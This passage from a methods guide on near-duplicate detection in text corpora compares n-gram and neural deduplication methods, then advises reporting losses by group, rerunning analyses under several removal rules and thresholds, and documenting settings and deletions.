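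Two articles counted as duplicates if they came from the same source article, however much an editor had cut or a scanner had garbled them. Different articles that shared a quotation did not count. Duplicate pairs in the test set had an average 5-gram Jaccard similarity of only 23%, and 19% of the pairs had no 10-gram in common.

The study compared four methods using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well each method's groups match the correct ones. A perfect match scores 100 and random grouping scores about 0.

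| Method | Both years | 1930 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash with LSH | 73.7 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
| Full n-gram comparison | 75.0 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| Embeddings from a trained neural network | 91.5 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
| Embeddings, then a second network that reads both articles | 93.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 |

The neural methods did much better, especially on the poorer scans from 1930. Training on labelled duplicates was essential, though, as the same kind of network without it scored 70.0, below both n-gram methods. The hashing method was also weak by current standards, with only ten hash functions.

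In a sample of the embedding method's mistakes, 48 of 50 false matches were separate reports of the same story, often from competing agencies. Deleting these matches would remove independent reporting. Of 50 missed pairs, 16 involved very poor scans and 24 involved articles with a large part missing.

A newer test shows that the best method depends on the kind of copying. In November 2026, Metales and colleagues published labels for 250 pairs of news articles that seemed to cover the same event but had little wording in common. The two annotators agreed that 100 pairs were independent reports and 63 shared a source. Plain 5-gram similarity separated the two groups best, with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.61 to 0.76 for embeddings and other neural methods.

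The result was different for articles rewritten by language models. With the threshold set to flag 5% of a comparison set of other articles, matching 5-grams found 6% of the rewrites, the best embedding model found 75%, and counting the names, dates and figures that two articles shared found 91%. But an earlier version of that count, which also included quotations, recognised only 17% of the same-source articles written by journalists, who usually add details of their own.

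### Comparing losses between groups

An average loss can hide the near-total removal of a small group's text. Suppose a program deletes 10% of a 100,000-word corpus, including 4,700 of the 5,000 words written by one author. That author loses 94% of their text, while everyone else loses 5,300 of 95,000 words, or under 6%. Researchers should therefore report losses separately by author, source, language and date, and read samples from the groups that lost the most.

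A summary of how the corpus's composition changed can't replace this comparison. In Xin's audit, the collections that gained share under the loosest rule gained only 0.11 percentage points in total. But the rule removed less than 1% of the problems, so the shares couldn't have changed much. Removing an entire source of 500 problems would have changed that figure by only about 0.03 points.

Unequal losses aren't always a mistake. Arakelyan and colleagues used the same method on Armenian and Russian news gathered by the same crawler. It removed 22.4% of the Armenian documents and 0.9% of the Russian ones, a difference they attribute to more reprinting in the Armenian press. Checking a sample of deletions from each language, and whether the method finds planted copies, would help test that explanation. In scanned newspapers, n-gram methods group articles from 1930 far less accurately than those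 from 1974, so an apparent change in reprinting over time might only reflect better scans.

It also matters whether matches fall within a source or between sources. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) compares real software tools for AI systems with the tools in BFCL, a test of whether models can use such software. At a similarity threshold of 0.70, 2.8% of the real tools and 16.7% of the BFCL tools had a near-duplicate, but these percentages reflect different kinds of repetition. All the near-duplicates among the real tools belonged to the same project, which might offer similar functions for listing and creating a record, while nearly all those in BFCL were in separate tasks.

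### Repeating the analysis under other rules

Researchers should run their analysis at least three times: with nothing removed, with one copy kept from each group, and with every copy removed. Suppose two forums each have 500 original posts about a policy, of which 240 are favourable in forum A and 260 in forum B. Someone also pastes one favourable notice into forum A 100 times.

| Rule | Favourable in A | Favourable in B | Difference |
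|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 56.7% | 52.0% | A higher by 4.7 points |
| One copy kept | 48.1% | 52.0% | B higher by 3.9 points |
| Every copy removed | 48.0% | 52.0% | B higher by 4.0 points |

A finding that changes sign, as this one does, is not established. Forum A appears more favourable only if one notice is counted as 100 opinions. The table does not establish that forum B is more favourable either, because the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points.

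Test scores can be compared in the same way. The organisers of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, scored the same results once with near-duplicates left in and once with each group of them reduced to one passage, according to *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025).

Researchers should also run the analysis at several thresholds. Metales and colleagues found copies at other outlets for 19.9% of their articles at a threshold of 0.5 and for 17.4% at 0.7, so their estimate hardly depends on the threshold. In Xin's audit, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.98 reduced the removals from 16,067 to 1,106, so any conclusion about the number of removals would depend on the threshold chosen.

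Researchers should choose thresholds before looking at the results, or they may be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer they expected. Xin chose five in advance and planned to use the lowest at which at least 90% of the flagged pairs were real matches, counting uncertain cases as errors. None reached 90%, and Xin reported that instead of lowering the target.

Running a second program is also useful, but similar totals don't mean that two programs deleted the same text. The two programs compared on Armenian news flagged 22.4% and 23.5% of the full corpus, but many of their duplicate groups differed in the smaller sample.

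### What a methods section should state

A reader who wants to judge or repeat a removal needs the settings as well as the totals. The table gives an invented example for a study of opinions on a forum.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Passages of at least 50 words, starting anywhere in a post |
| Preparation | Lowercase, punctuation removed, numbers kept |
| Search | Winnowing with 5-word n-grams, across the whole corpus at once |
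| Alignment | By character: 2 for a match, −1 for a mismatch, −5 to open a gap, −0.5 to extend it |
| Threshold | A score of at least 400, and at least 80% of the highest possible score |
| Text deleted | Matched text and unmatched gaps of up to 10 characters, but never a separate line |
| Grouping | Each copy must match the kept copy directly |
| Retention rule | One copy per group |
| Choice of original | Earliest post; groups with unclear dates left out of comparisons between authors |
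| Checks | The five word counts, the false-deletion rate with its interval, the test for missed copies, losses by group, and results under other rules |

Seemingly minor details can change the outcome. The Armenian pipeline replaced every digit with zero before comparing texts, which has the same effect as Wang and colleagues' placeholder for numbers. *Olmo 3* gives the number of shards for each step, 32 for near-duplicate documents and 56 for repeated passages. Readers need these numbers to estimate how many copies survived.

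Researchers should also keep a record that allows every deletion to be restored. For each deletion, it should give the document's identifier, the start and end positions, the deleted text, the duplicate group and the location of the copy that was kept. If copyright prevents them from publishing the text, they can publish the identifiers and positions with a program that rebuilds the corpus from its source, as Metales and colleagues do for their news articles.

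Kocur published the full lists of excluded documents and the rules behind them, along with 249 doubtful documents that stayed in the corpus. A separate log stores the filter settings behind each earlier rejection, so that relaxing a filter brings the affected documents back for review. But this record begins after an initial cleaning step, which removed 16.1% of the bytes from the scanned documents that Kocur could check. This step dropped lines with too few alphabetic words, and those lines contained 52% of all the digits, many of them in tables and price lists. Anyone who needs those lines, such as a historian of prices, would have to download the scans' text again.
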